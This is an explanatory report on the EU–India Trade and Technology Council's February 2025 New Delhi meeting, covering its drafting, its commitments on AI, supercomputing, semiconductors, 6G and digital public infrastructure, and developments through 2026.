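# The Second EU–India Trade and Technology Council Meeting, New Delhi, February 2025

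## How the council works and how the New Delhi statement was agreed

The EU–India Trade and Technology Council (TTC) is a standing forum where members of the European Commission and Indian ministers discuss trade, technology and the security questions that involve both. It held its second ministerial meeting in New Delhi on 28 February 2025. Three commissioners co-chaired for the EU: Henna Virkkunen (tech sovereignty, security and democracy), Maroš Šefčovič (trade and economic security) and Ekaterina Zaharieva (startups, research and innovation). Their Indian co-chairs were S. Jaishankar, the external affairs minister, Piyush Goyal, the commerce and industry minister, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology. The six agreed a text on artificial intelligence, semiconductors, 6G, digital public infrastructure, clean technology and trade. The European External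 Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, published it as *Joint statement on the second meeting of the EU-India Trade and Technology* (2025), referred to here as the New Delhi statement.

The meeting was part of a much larger visit to India on 27 and 28 February by Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and the College of Commissioners. The College is made up of the Commission's 27 political members, one from each EU member state. No College had visited India before. India's Ministry of External Affairs counted 21 commissioners in its *Brief on India-EU Bilateral Relations* (2026), so some members evidently did not travel, though people tend to describe the delegation as the whole College. The ministry also counted 20 bilateral meetings between commissioners and their Indian counterparts.

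### What the TTC is

Von der Leyen and Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, announced the TTC in New Delhi on 25 April 2022. In their joint press release, which India Education Diary carried as *EU-India*, they called it a "strategic coordination mechanism". The EU had set up a similar body with the United States the year before. The TTC was India's first such body with any partner, according to the Commission's press release *EU and India strengthen strategic partnership with third Trade and Technology Council* (2026).

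More than nine months passed before the TTC formally existed. On 6 February 2023 the Council of the European Union, a separate body of member states' ministers, approved a founding statement and terms of reference, both contained in its *Joint Statement on the establishment of the EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2023). Under those terms the TTC gives political direction, turns leaders' decisions into technical work and reports back to them. The terms include no budget or joint secretariat, and each side picks its own coordinating office.

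Three working groups of officials do most of the work, meeting as often as they need to between ministerial meetings. The first covers strategic technologies, digital governance and digital connectivity, including AI, chips, supercomputing and telecoms. The second covers clean and green technologies. The third covers trade, investment and resilient value chains, meaning supply chains that can survive a shock. The terms of reference also allowed these groups to absorb older bodies, such as a joint task force on AI and a working group on information technology. By July 2026, India's Ministry of External Affairs had reported that several other dialogues now ran under the TTC. Negotiators for the free trade agreement, and for parallel deals on investment protection and protected product names, worked on a separate track, and the TTC only received reports from them.

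The terms provided for two EU co-chairs, one for digital technology and one for trade, so Zaharieva's presence in New Delhi was an addition. India has had three co-chairs from the start. Jaishankar and Goyal have co-chaired every ministerial meeting so far, while the EU's team changed completely with the new Commission.

The New Delhi statement is what the EU calls a non-binding instrument, a text that states political intent and creates no legal duty. Neither side can take the other to court over it, and no company or member state acquires a right or an obligation. It can still have effects, because the people who agreed it run the departments concerned, and their promise that two offices will exchange information gives their officials an instruction to act on. The statement does not itself release any money. The joint research budget of about €60 million that it mentions had to come from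 Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and matching Indian funds, each with its own procedures. Much of the wording is cautious even by the standards of such texts, and several of the promises are only to "explore" something. One sentence, on semiconductors, uses the word "shall", which drafters normally keep for treaties, but it has no more legal force than the rest.

### Five weeks of drafting

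Even a text without legal force needs the approval of the EU's member states. The best account of how the New Delhi statement got that approval is the Council of the European Union's *Second EU-India Trade and Technology Council (New Delhi, 28 February 2025)* (2025), a note of 25 February from the Council's secretariat to the Permanent Representatives Committee. The committee consists of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, who prepare the Council's decisions. The note covers only the EU side.

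On 23 January 2025 the Commission informed the ambassadors that it intended to negotiate a joint statement with India. *2nd Ministerial meeting of the EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2025), held in the Austrian Parliament's public register of the EU documents it receives, is a draft of the statement's trade section dated 28 January, when the meeting was still planned for 27 February. The Commission took this and other partial drafts to the Council's specialist committees on trade, telecommunications and research between 30 January and 13 February.

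The ambassadors agreed to the negotiation on 4 February. The Commission circulated the first complete text on 12 February, and two days later the ambassadors went through it and asked the Commission to negotiate improvements with the Indian side. The ministers in the Council did not formally approve the negotiation until 18 February. They did so without debate, as an "A" item, which is largely a formality once the ambassadors have agreed.

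A revised draft followed on 20 February. The ambassadors examined it the next day and repeated their earlier request to the Commission. The draft also did not take account of what the Council's secretariat called "substantial trade-related amendments introduced later by India". The Commission circulated a third version on 25 February, three days before the meeting.

The note does not specify India's amendments, how many of them were included in the third version, or what the ambassadors had wanted improved. The trade section of the finished statement includes a paragraph on the EU's carbon border levy, a charge on carbon-intensive imports that India considers unfair. That paragraph is poor evidence of a late Indian intervention, because the two sides had already promised to work on the subject in their first joint statement, in May 2023.

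On 25 February the secretariat asked the ambassadors to accept the third version and to let the Council approve it by written procedure, in which governments reply in writing without meeting. It also asked for permission to adjust the text afterwards if necessary for both sides to agree, provided the substance and intent stayed the same. Presumably the wording was still not quite settled with India.

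The EU used the Council route again in 2026. For the next ministerial meeting, on 15 July, the Austrian Parliament's *Third Meeting of the India-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2026) lists a draft statement dated 19 June and further documents dated 6 and 9 July. The member states therefore had a draft 26 days before the meeting, compared with 16 days for the first complete text in 2025.

### What the leaders added

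After the visit, Modi and von der Leyen issued a separate text, the EEAS's *Leaders' Statement following the visit of President of the European Commission* (2025). It covers a much wider range of subjects than the ministers' statement, including defence, the Indo-Pacific, the war in Ukraine and a planned transport corridor through the Middle East, and only a small part of it concerns the TTC.

The two leaders had created the TTC, so they could direct its work. They welcomed the progress the ministers had made and instructed the TTC to deepen its work on economic security, supply chains, market access, semiconductors, AI, supercomputing, 6G, digital public infrastructure and clean-technology research. Almost all of this was already in the ministers' text, so the instruction was essentially to continue the same work with more emphasis on outcomes.

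Two other passages mattered more for what came later. The ministers had committed to meeting within a year, whereas the leaders asked for the next TTC meeting "at an early date", naming semiconductors as a reason to hold it. The leaders did set a deadline for the free trade agreement, the end of 2025. They also announced a joint Strategic Agenda for the next EU–India summit, and the two sides eventually used this agenda to take up reform of the TTC.

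### Promised dates and actual ones

Under its terms of reference, the TTC should meet at least once a year, alternating between the EU and India, but it has not met that often. After the first meeting, in Brussels on 16 May 2023, the co-chairs announced that the next would take place in India in early 2024, as Daily Excelsior reported in *India, EU committed to deepening partnership to accelerate growth*. They repeated the plan on 24 November 2023, when they held a video call to review the working groups' progress. They now wanted to hold the meeting back-to-back with an EU–India summit, according to NDTV's *India-European Union Sign Pact On Semiconductors Ahead Of Key Trade Meet* (2023). Neither event happened in early 2024. The ministers met on 28 February 2025, more than 21 months after their first meeting, and the summit took place on 27 January 2026. The New Delhi statement contains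 no explanation for the gap.

The third meeting was also late, though by less. It was due "within one year" of the New Delhi meeting, or by the end of February 2026. At the January summit, a month before that deadline, the leaders changed the plan to "Brussels in 2026". Their joint statement, included in the Council of the European Union's *EU-India Summit (New Delhi, 27 January 2026)* (2026), again gave no reason. The meeting took place on 15 July 2026, about four and a half months late. The Commission's press release on it gave no date for a fourth meeting, which India would host if the venues keep alternating.

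Both governments call the July 2026 meeting the third, so they do not count the November 2023 call. The terms of reference do allow virtual meetings, however, and if the call qualifies as one, 2024 is the only calendar year since the TTC's creation in which its co-chairs did not meet.

### Criticism and the planned upgrade

In *Tapping into the Momentum*, a policy brief for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, Kathuria and Sánchez-Cacicedo (2025) found weak coordination in the TTC, both within each side's administration and between governments and the private sector. They called the division into three working groups "artificial" because the interests at stake span all three, and warned that officials working in silos could make poor decisions or none. They also wanted companies, investors and researchers involved from the beginning. They thought the Initiative on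 Critical and Emerging Technology, an India–US programme under the two countries' national security councils, had done better at involving industry. They proposed, among other remedies, that a committee of senior figures from both sides regularly supervise the TTC's work.

The brief draws mostly on published documents and interviews with a few European experts, and Kathuria and Sánchez-Cacicedo do not describe a specific TTC project that failed for lack of coordination. But the New Delhi statement supports their point about silos, at least in how it formally divides the work. It assigns semiconductor supply chains to the digital group, although another group has value chains in its title. It assigns hydrogen research to the clean-technology group and hydrogen supply chains to the trade group.

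The terms of reference had promised "structured and proactive" outreach to companies and civil society at all levels, and during the November 2023 call the co-chairs asked for more intensive consultation before the next meeting. The results by February 2025 included a matchmaking event for battery-recycling startups and an agreement between the two sides' 6G industry associations. These were single initiatives, and companies still had no regular channel into the TTC as a whole. A 2025 Council of the European Union document on the planned Strategic Agenda lists improving coordination as an aim for the whole EU–India relationship.

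The two sides responded in that agenda, the European Union's *Towards 2030* (2026), which their leaders endorsed at the January 2026 summit. It commits them to strengthening the TTC's "profile and purview" and giving it a "business dimension". A new EU–India Business Forum is to meet regularly and feed companies' views into all strands of the TTC's work. The TTC will widen its discussions of economic security to cover research security and the protection of sensitive technologies. It will also review progress on the agenda's chapters on prosperity and technology.

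Some of this is close to what Kathuria and Sánchez-Cacicedo had suggested. Under the agenda, the Strategic Partnership Review, an existing meeting of senior officials, "could" monitor implementation, so it might serve as the supervising committee they proposed. But in July 2026 the ministers gave their new list of actions to the same three working groups and told them to report regularly. Neither the agenda nor the New Delhi statement creates legal obligations or commits money.

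At the July meeting, the two sides also committed to finishing the "upgrade" of the TTC by the end of 2026. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioners Šefčovič and Zaharieva*, Zaharieva explained the need for an upgrade by recalling an agreement in Delhi half a year earlier to make the meetings practical enough that citizens and businesses could "actually understand why we have it".

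The upgrade still appears to be pending in early December 2026. *India, EU resolve to boost tech and investment ties* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that senior officials discussed the TTC at the Strategic Partnership Review in New Delhi on 9 November, but there has been no sign since then that the work is complete. Modi's next trip to Brussels would be an obvious occasion to announce the upgrade. *India's Modi to sign EU trade deal in Brussels in December* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that António Costa, the president of the European Council, expects him there to sign the free trade agreement, probably just before EU leaders meet on 17 December, though Costa spoke only of the trade deal.

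## What the two sides agreed on artificial intelligence

The New Delhi statement covers artificial intelligence in four sentences, in the part on the TTC's first working group. The ministers named two bodies that were to work together, the European AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission, and pointed to research on supercomputers that was already under way and funded. The four sentences contain no sum of money, deadline or measurable result.

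### The four sentences

In the text published by the EEAS, the EU and India reaffirmed their support for AI that is "safe, secure, trustworthy, human-centric, sustainable and responsible" and said they would promote it internationally. They did not define the six adjectives or say who would do the promoting. The EU has a long and detailed AI law and India has none, so they probably could not have agreed on principles much more specific than these.

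The second sentence is more specific about who should act. The AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission agreed to deepen their cooperation, encourage innovation and exchange information on "common open research questions for developing trustworthy AI". Both offices have staff, so they can do this cheaply and without new legislation. The ministers did not list the questions or say how often the offices should talk. Open research questions could include how to detect bias in a language with little test data, for example, but would hardly include what a developer has told the AI Office in confidence about its model.

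In the third sentence, "they" agreed to enhance cooperation on large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on very large amounts of text to process and produce language. "They" could mean the two offices or the two sides in general, but the European Commission's *Key outcomes of the second EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2025) attaches the LLM work to the two offices, which seems the natural reading. The ministers left open what this cooperation would involve, which might be training a model together, sharing training text or just comparing tests. The same sentence includes a promise to use AI for human development and the common good, including through joint projects on tools and frameworks for ethical and responsible AI. These projects come closest to something an outsider could check, by seeing whether a joint tool exists.

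The fourth sentence links all of this to research on high-performance computing (HPC), the use of supercomputers for large scientific or AI workloads. The new work was to build on progress in applying HPC to natural hazards, climate change and bioinformatics. This work had funding, but the ministers did not give the amount.

### A regulator and a funder

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission and oversees general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and many other products, under the EU's AI Act. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents from a model's developer, evaluate the model, require changes and impose fines. This applies to American and Chinese developers too if they offer their models in the EU. The Act's duties for these developers took effect in August 2025, so at the time of the February meeting the office was still preparing for its main job.

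The IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian government launched in 2024, funds computing power, Indian-built models, a platform for datasets, university courses and labs, and startups. It cannot impose fines. Its computing plan grew from 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, to more than 38,000, according to *Can the EU and India build AI together?* (2026), a paper from CEIAS, a Bratislava think tank on Asia. The Indian company Sarvam AI used the Mission's chips to train two open-source models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. India also funds eight projects on AI safety tools, such as tools for auditing algorithms and detecting deepfakes.

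This difference limits how the two can cooperate. The AI Office cannot share its enforcement powers with India, and the Mission cannot promise that Indian companies will follow EU rules. They can exchange research, test methods and data, which is roughly what the second sentence provides for. Their work also partly overlaps, because the AI Office promotes AI by helping public bodies and companies adopt it.

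For work on the risks of powerful models, though, the AI Office's closer counterpart is the India AI Safety Institute, which the Indian government's AI guidelines of November 2025 make responsible for technical expertise. In New Delhi, the ministers did not mention the institute, safety institutes in general, the testing of advanced models or the sharing of information about AI incidents. The last omission is a pity, because each side should in time have incident information to exchange. The AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the Indian guidelines propose a national incident database.

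### The supercomputing project

The supercomputing work goes back to an agreement the EU and India signed virtually in November 2022. According to Digital Watch's *India and the EU collaborate on High-Performance Computing*, the EU did not activate its part until February 2024. India's IT ministry then invited proposals from researchers in the same three fields that the ministers later listed in New Delhi. The ministry also wanted early-warning systems that could handle several kinds of hazard at once, and it offered successful teams access to supercomputers in both the EU and India.

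The result on the European side was GANANA, a project that began on 1 February 2025, four weeks before the ministers met. The "progress" they proposed to build on therefore consisted largely of getting the project funded and started. GANANA did not hold its launch symposium in Stockholm until May.

KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm coordinates GANANA. EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, lists ten other participants from six more European countries and gives the overall budget as €4,999,523. The money comes from Horizon Europe. The Commission reported in February 2025 that both sides had confirmed financial support, but gave no figure for India's contribution.

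The Indian partners include the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), the India Meteorological Department and the Institute for Seismological Research. They work with three existing European centres of excellence: BioExcel in the life sciences, ChEESE in earthquakes and other geophysical hazards, and ESiWACE3 in weather and climate. According to PDC, KTH's supercomputing centre, the machines are LUMI in Finland, LEONARDO in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and AIRAWAT in India. AIRAWAT is an AI supercomputer at C-DAC in Pune, and Computer Weekly reported that it ranked 75th on one edition of the Top500 list.

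Official pages give different end dates for GANANA. PDC and LUMI list January 2028, and CINECA, the Italian partner, lists 31 January, which would make it a three-year project. CSC, the Finnish partner, lists 31 March 2028, and EuroHPC JU lists 31 December 2028. January is the safest guess because it is the coordinator's date, but the later dates could reflect an extension.

Most of GANANA is not strictly AI work. In *GANANA*, Bergh (2025) describes a project to make scientific software faster and more reliable, with exchanges of staff and computing time. KTH's share is mainly to speed up GROMACS, which simulates how molecules move. Bergh mentions one AI task, a framework for predicting which peptides (short pieces of protein) will provoke an immune response. The subject tags on *Strengthening EU-India collaboration in high-performance computing*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of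 research projects, include software, genetics and seismology but not AI. The tags are weak evidence because a partly automatic system assigns them, but they fit Bergh's account.

CEIAS is generous in presenting GANANA as a notable example of AI research cooperation. The Commission claimed only that the project would help build capacity for AI applications. Researchers who learn to share AIRAWAT and LUMI for climate models could later share them for language models, but the project's objectives do not commit them to that.

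The year before, the two sides had opened a competition much closer to the paragraph's subject. *India EU Joint Call for Proposal* (2024), from India's Department of Science and Technology, invited Indian researchers to join a Horizon Europe call on "explainable and robust" AI, meaning systems that can give meaningful reasons for their output and keep working properly in real-world conditions. Dham, in *Explainable & Robust AI*, puts the budget at €15 million, which is three times what the EU side of GANANA has and enough for two projects at €7.5 million each. Dham and Garg told applicants in *EU-INDIA R&I Cooperation* that the department had earmarked the call for Indian co-funding. The call closed in September 2024. It is unclear why the ministers, who wanted joint work on trustworthy AI, cited supercomputing as their foundation and left this call out.

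### The changing text, 2023 to 2026

The New Delhi paragraph was the most detailed of the three that the TTC's ministers have agreed on AI.

| Ministerial statement | What the two sides would do on AI | Bodies or forums named |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels, May 2023 | Coordinate internationally; explore bilateral cooperation on trustworthy and responsible AI | Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence |
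| New Delhi, February 2025 | Exchange information on research questions; cooperate on LLMs; develop tools and frameworks for ethical AI | European AI Office; IndiaAI Mission |
| Brussels, July 2026 | Share best practice on adopting AI, possibly in healthcare; explore a Joint AI Roadmap | AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, February 2026 |

As Daily Excelsior reported it, the 2023 commitment mostly concerned the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an existing international initiative of governments and experts launched in 2020 to connect AI theory with practice. Delivorias (2024), in *EU-India Trade and Technology Council*, a briefing for the European Parliament, noted that the two sides were coordinating while the EU was finishing its AI Act and India had a national AI programme and a draft data policy. Moving from the 2023 commitment to two named offices with a research agenda was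 progress, at least on paper.

Between the second and third meetings, the leaders went further than their ministers had. In September 2025 the European Commission's *Joint Communication on a New Strategic EU-India Agenda* (2025) proposed cooperation on large language models, multilingual datasets and AI for healthcare, agriculture and climate action, and proposed involving the India AI Safety Institute to expand "AI safety, testing, and evaluation". The leaders adopted nearly all of this wording in the strategic agenda they endorsed in January 2026, which is annexed to the Council of the European Union's *India-EU Joint Statement* (2026). They also agreed to coordinate in UN and other international discussions of AI governance. On supercomputing, they added reciprocal access to machines, common benchmarks and joint doctoral programmes. The agenda therefore covers testing and safety institutes,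 which were missing in New Delhi, but it still omits incident sharing.

In July 2026 the ministers did not mention large language models, the AI Office or the IndiaAI Mission. According to the European Union's press release, they were "exploring best practices for AI innovation, such as in healthcare", and promised to "reflect" on more supercomputing work, including a coordinated project in the same three fields as GANANA. The Tribune's *India, EU reaffirm strategic partnership at 3rd Trade and Technology Council* highlighted an AI roadmap in its summary of the meeting, but the ministers had only agreed to explore one.

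There is some evidence of contact between the two offices. On 31 October 2025, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, and Juha Heikkilä of the AI Office both spoke at a discussion in Europe on EU–India AI cooperation. ECDPM, the think tank that organised the discussion, reports in *Full-stack ahead* (2025) that Krishnan called for cooperation on everything from basic AI models to talent and investment. EU and Indian officials were due to meet on digital cooperation under the TTC that afternoon, but what they discussed is not public.

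The AI Office also went to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. CADE's *EU AI Office to host two sessions at India AI Impact Summit* lists two planned panels, one on AI in public services and one on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements. At the end of the second panel, the moderator suggested that other countries could sign up to the standards in the code's safety chapters (Digital Watch, *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance*, 2026). This might appeal to India more than the Act itself, because the Indian guidelines also favour voluntary commitments. But no Indian official appears in Digital Watch's transcript, where the speakers are a member of the European Parliament, a governance scholar and a third panellist, Paula Goldman, who talked about companies' trust in AI.

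Henna Virkkunen, the EU's lead co-chair for technology, was due to meet her Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, on the last day of the summit, according to the European Commission. She endorsed the summit's declaration for the EU, which counts as promoting a shared vision internationally, although many other countries were involved. The new AI programmes announced there were for Europeans. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) lists a competition to build large European models and separate calls for European healthcare organisations and AI experts. The only initiative on that list that involved India was an office to help Indian IT workers move to the EU.

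There has been contact, some of it senior, but there is no public sign of a joint tool, dataset or published list of research questions from the AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission. In their remarks after the July meeting, Virkkunen and her colleagues mentioned only one AI achievement, the summit declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs described the TTC meeting in its brief on EU relations that month but did not mention AI.

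### The case for practical, multilingual AI

Two groups of European-based analysts have argued that the EU and India should concentrate on applied AI, especially languages. *From Strategy to Implementation* (Baum and Sharma, 2026), a policy brief for the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin, proposes making language technology the partnership's "flagship". CEIAS reached much the same view three months later.

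Part of their argument is about scale. CEIAS cites an estimate that the EU had about 4.8% of the world's AI computing clusters by capacity in May 2025, against 74.5% for the United States and 14.1% for China. India's 38,000 GPUs compare with the 450,000 planned for a single OpenAI site in Texas. Neither partner seems likely to build the most capable models. Most countries aren't trying to, and need systems that work in their hospitals, farms and public offices, and in their own languages.

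The EU has 24 official languages and India has 22, and many of them have little good digital text. Baum and Sharma propose linking a European alliance for language technologies with India's BHASHINI, BharatGen and AI4Bharat programmes. They would start with jointly funded benchmarks (standard tests of how well a model handles each language) and common rules for data quality and licensing. The programme would also include open-source models. CEIAS adds public-sector translation, voice interfaces and document analysis to these proposals.

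Baum and Sharma also argue on commercial grounds that Europe needs customers for its supercomputing centres, which cost a lot to build whether or not anyone uses them, and that Indian startups need affordable computing. They suggest a more concrete exchange than anything the ministers have written down, in which Indian firms would rent time on European machines remotely and the IndiaAI Mission would contribute public-sector datasets.

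Cooperation faces considerable obstacles, some of them on the Indian side. CEIAS reports that 16% of India's AI papers include an author from abroad, the smallest share among the top ten research countries, and that India spends about 0.6% of its GDP on research and development. Labelled data in Indian languages is scarce. Baum and Sharma worry that the IndiaAI Mission has too little money and still depends on American companies, which also have the closest ties to India's best research institutes. (Their brief belongs to a think-tank network that Amazon supports, though arguing for less dependence on American technology does little to serve Amazon's interests.) They judge that the cooperation so far is still mostly "strategic intent".

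CEIAS is less worried about regulation. The EU and India can compare test methods without adopting each other's rules, and CEIAS recommends sandboxes, where companies try out a system under supervision before releasing it. Sharing personal data would be harder. Baum and Sharma want any shared datasets to come with EU-grade safeguards, and Indian agencies might not accept that condition in exchange for access.

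Much of the practical cooperation that CEIAS describes also takes place outside the TTC. France and India have a declaration on AI that covers LLMs and language diversity, Germany has an AI pact with India, and the Indian company HCLTech runs a business AI lab in Munich with the German software group SAP. A TTC programme would have to offer something these arrangements do not, perhaps coverage of all the EU's languages.

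Neither paper really addresses a weakness in the language argument. Tamil text is of little direct use to someone building an Estonian system, so the partners have less data to pool than the word "multilingual" suggests and could mostly share methods. CEIAS also gives no test results showing that the smaller Indian models, which their makers market as covering all 22 languages, beat the large American or Chinese models in those languages. If they don't, an Indian or Estonian ministry may simply buy the larger model. A joint benchmark would be a fairly cheap way to compare the models, and the two offices could start on one under the existing 2025 wording.

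## Semiconductors, 6G and digital public infrastructure

The ministers had more to build on in these areas than in AI. By February 2025 the two sides had a 15-month-old memorandum on semiconductors, and their 6G industry associations had signed a separate one. They had less to build on in digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared systems, such as digital identity, payments and document wallets, that public and private services run on. However, DPI is the area where officials have since signed a new arrangement, on electronic signatures.

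### Semiconductors

Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, signed the semiconductor memorandum with Ashwini Vaishnaw in November 2023. The Indian government dates the signature to 21 November in PMIndia's *Cabinet approves MoU between India and the European Commission*, whereas ERA Portal Austria's *EU and India sign agreement on semiconductors* (2023) dates it to 24 November, when the Commission announced it. The two men may have signed earlier and held the news for the co-chairs' video call the same day as the announcement. The discrepancy has no practical effect because the memorandum has no end date and runs until both sides agree that they have achieved its aims or one of them withdraws.

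Under the memorandum, the two sides intended to share information about their chip industries, train workers, and find joint research projects for their universities, institutes and companies, especially in advanced packaging, chip design and raw materials. They would also tell each other what public subsidies they had granted, to keep competition fair. India was paying companies to build chip factories and assembly plants, and the EU had passed its own Chips Act that year, so each had some reason to fear that the other would outbid it. The ministers did not return to chip subsidies in New Delhi.

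The ministers were more specific about research, although they agreed only to "explore" it. They again listed chip design, an obvious area for India to contribute to because engineers do it on computers and need no factory. They also listed heterogeneous integration, which means combining separately made chips in one package, such as a processor from one factory and memory from another. This lets a manufacturer use the most expensive production process only for the part that needs it.

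The last technical item in the text the EEAS published is the unclear phrase "technology development for advanced processes for process design kit". A process design kit is the set of files a chip factory gives designers so that they can design chips it can make. The files describe the components the factory can produce, how they behave electrically and how close together they can be placed. An engineer in Bengaluru needs the kit for a European production line to start designing a chip for it, and can then do the work without leaving India. Factories guard these files closely, so an agreement to share them would be worth more than most of the other items in the EEAS paragraph, but the ministers did not say whose kits they meant.

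On training, the EU and India went beyond agreeing to explore cooperation and "committed to developing" a dedicated programme of talent exchanges and semiconductor skills for students and young professionals. They set no budget or start date and named no organisation to run it.

The next ministerial statement, from Brussels in July 2026, contains two concrete proposals on chips, according to The Tribune's *India-EU Trade and Technology Council advances cooperation across 3 key working groups*. The first is a joint roundtable at Semicon India 2026, the Indian government's annual chip conference. The second is to explore cooperation between design facilities under the India Semiconductor Mission, the government body that runs India's chip programme, and the pilot lines set up under the EU Chips Act. Pilot lines are small production lines where researchers and companies test new processes before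 commercial factories adopt them. If it goes ahead, this cooperation could give Indian designers somewhere in Europe to have experimental chips made, and it would almost certainly require the design kits discussed in 2025.

It is unclear whether the India–EU roundtable took place. SEMICON India's *Strategic International Roundtables* lists it as a planned invitation-only session, alongside others with the United States, Japan and Southeast Asia. The conference went ahead in September. Prokerala's *56 MoUs at 'SEMICON India' strengthen collaborations in design, manufacturing, research* (2026), an agency report based on the official results, mentions Dutch and Swedish pavilions but no India–EU roundtable. The session is also missing from the agenda in the India Semiconductor Mission's *SEMICON India 2026*. That is weak evidence, since the agenda also omits the American and Japanese roundtables,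 and organisers often leave closed meetings off a public programme. European companies had other chances to talk to Indian officials, as the agenda lists speakers from Infineon, NXP, ASML and Merck.

There is even less evidence of the talent programme, which probably does not exist yet, at least under that description. The Tribune's summary of the July 2026 statement mentions only "capacity building" in semiconductors. A month earlier, companies and officials at a business forum in New Delhi had called for the two sides to improve chip skills together under the TTC, which would be an odd request if a dedicated programme were already running.

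The EU's delegation to India and the Indian IT ministry organised that forum, held on 4 June (EEAS, *EU and India Host First Tech Business Forum in New Delhi*, 2026). Its participants made proposals but could not commit either side. According to a summary of the day, *EU-IN TTC Business Forum* (2026), they favoured chip design, packaging and "mid-level manufacturing" over the most advanced processors. They also wanted better shared data on the supply chain, and to attract investors by pooling demand from makers of electric vehicles, renewable energy equipment and robots. This seems realistic, because a factory needs customers as much as subsidies, and cars and power equipment use many chips that are several generations old.

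India has meanwhile been spending heavily on its own chip programmes. The first was worth about $8 billion, according to Nair's *EU-India Cooperation* (2026). Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister who took Vaishnaw's place at the July meeting, put the second, Semicon 2.0, at about $13.25 billion. Five of the 12 projects approved under the first programme were in commercial operation by September 2026, after Modi opened two production lines at the conference.

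At the press conference after the July meeting, Henna Virkkunen said that the EU needs alternative suppliers as well as capacity of its own, and that India matters for research on new chips because of its "very large pool of highly skilled talent" (The Pioneer, *India key EU chip partner*, 2026). So she was describing India mainly as a source of engineers. Open's *India-EU FTA* considers a larger role for India, as a credible alternative to China in semiconductors, but doubts it because deep structural gaps still hold India back. That objection is weaker against joint design work than against hopes of replacing Chinese factories.

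### 6G

6G is the next generation of mobile networks, which the industry expects to introduce around 2030. India and the EU each had an association of companies and researchers working on 6G before the New Delhi meeting. The Bharat 6G Alliance, which the Indian government launched in 2023, brings together Indian telecoms companies, universities and standards bodies. Its nearest European equivalent, the 6G Smart Networks and Services Industry Association, represents industry and researchers in the public–private partnership through which the EU funds much of its 6G research. Both associations work closely with government bodies but are not part of government.

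In New Delhi the ministers welcomed the memorandum between the two associations, which aimed to align research priorities and create secure telecommunications and resilient supply chains. The EU and India also promised to cooperate more on IT and telecoms standards, preferring global standards that let different suppliers' equipment work together.

Research agreed in 2025 could still influence the design of 6G, whereas by 2030 the same work would mostly improve a system that others had designed. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, sets out what a new generation of mobile technology should be able to do. Companies then submit competing technical proposals to 3GPP, a group of regional standards bodies that writes the detailed specifications. A proposal has a much better chance if its backers have already built and tested it and if companies from several regions support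 it. Once 3GPP has settled on a method, every phone and base station uses it, and the companies that hold patents on it can collect royalties for years.

India was late to influence the 5G standard. During 5G's development, its standards body pursued a variant called 5Gi to cover large rural areas with fewer masts. Indian operators worried that special equipment would cost them more, and 3GPP eventually added the variant's main features to the common standard. India might not have needed a separate version if European manufacturers had shared its interest in rural coverage from the beginning.

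Since February 2025 the governments have mostly repeated their support. In News On AIR's *India, EU reaffirm strategic cooperation in next-gen digital technologies, including 6G* (2026), published two days after the January 2026 summit, the Indian communications ministry was referring to the leaders' statement from the College of Commissioners' visit 11 months earlier. In July 2026 the ministers again agreed to deepen cooperation on 6G, but The Tribune's summary mentions no joint 6G project or common proposal to a standards body. The two associations may well have done more between themselves, since they can exchange research plans without a ministerial meeting.

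Participants in the June business forum, including Ericsson, Nokia and the Indian operator Reliance Jio, proposed joint work in 3GPP and the ITU, shared equipment testbeds, and common rules on patents. They also complained about how long it takes to certify telecoms equipment in both markets. Faster certification would help companies selling 5G equipment now.

6G came up again on 2 and 3 November at a conference in New Delhi on EU–India digital cooperation. The organisers were C-DAC, the Indian Institute of Technology Guwahati and INPACE, a European hub for digital partnerships with the Indo-Pacific. INPACE's *EU-India Digital Cooperation Conference 2026 Brings Together European and Indian Stakeholders* (2026) describes the event as support for the TTC's first working group, with semiconductors and DPI also on the programme.

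### Digital public infrastructure

India and the EU took different approaches to DPI. India quickly built large national systems: the Aadhaar identity number, the UPI payment network and DigiLocker, a government app for storing official documents such as driving licences and degree certificates. The EU began with law because its 27 member states had to recognise one another's systems. It has had common rules on electronic signatures since 2014, and a newer law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet.

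In New Delhi the ministers agreed to work towards interoperability between these systems, provided the systems respect human rights and protect personal data, privacy and intellectual property. They also stressed the need for mutual recognition of e-signatures but did not promise it.

A contract can illustrate the two ideas. Suppose a software company in Pune wants to sign a maintenance agreement with a machine-tool maker in Stuttgart. The Indian director signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only she controls, and attaches a certificate in which an Indian certifying authority vouches for her identity. The German company's software can check mathematically that nobody has altered the file since she signed it. But it cannot confirm that the certificate is trustworthy, because the Indian authority is not on the EU's lists of trusted providers. The software displays a warning,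 and a cautious lawyer in Stuttgart asks for a paper copy by courier.

Interoperability would remove the warning. Both companies' software would read the same formats and could look up the other side's trusted providers. Under mutual recognition, if the companies ended up in court, a German judge would give the Indian signature the same standing as a comparable European one, and an Indian judge would do likewise for the German signature. Either can exist without the other, so software may accept a signature that carries little legal weight, or show an error message for one that is legally valid.

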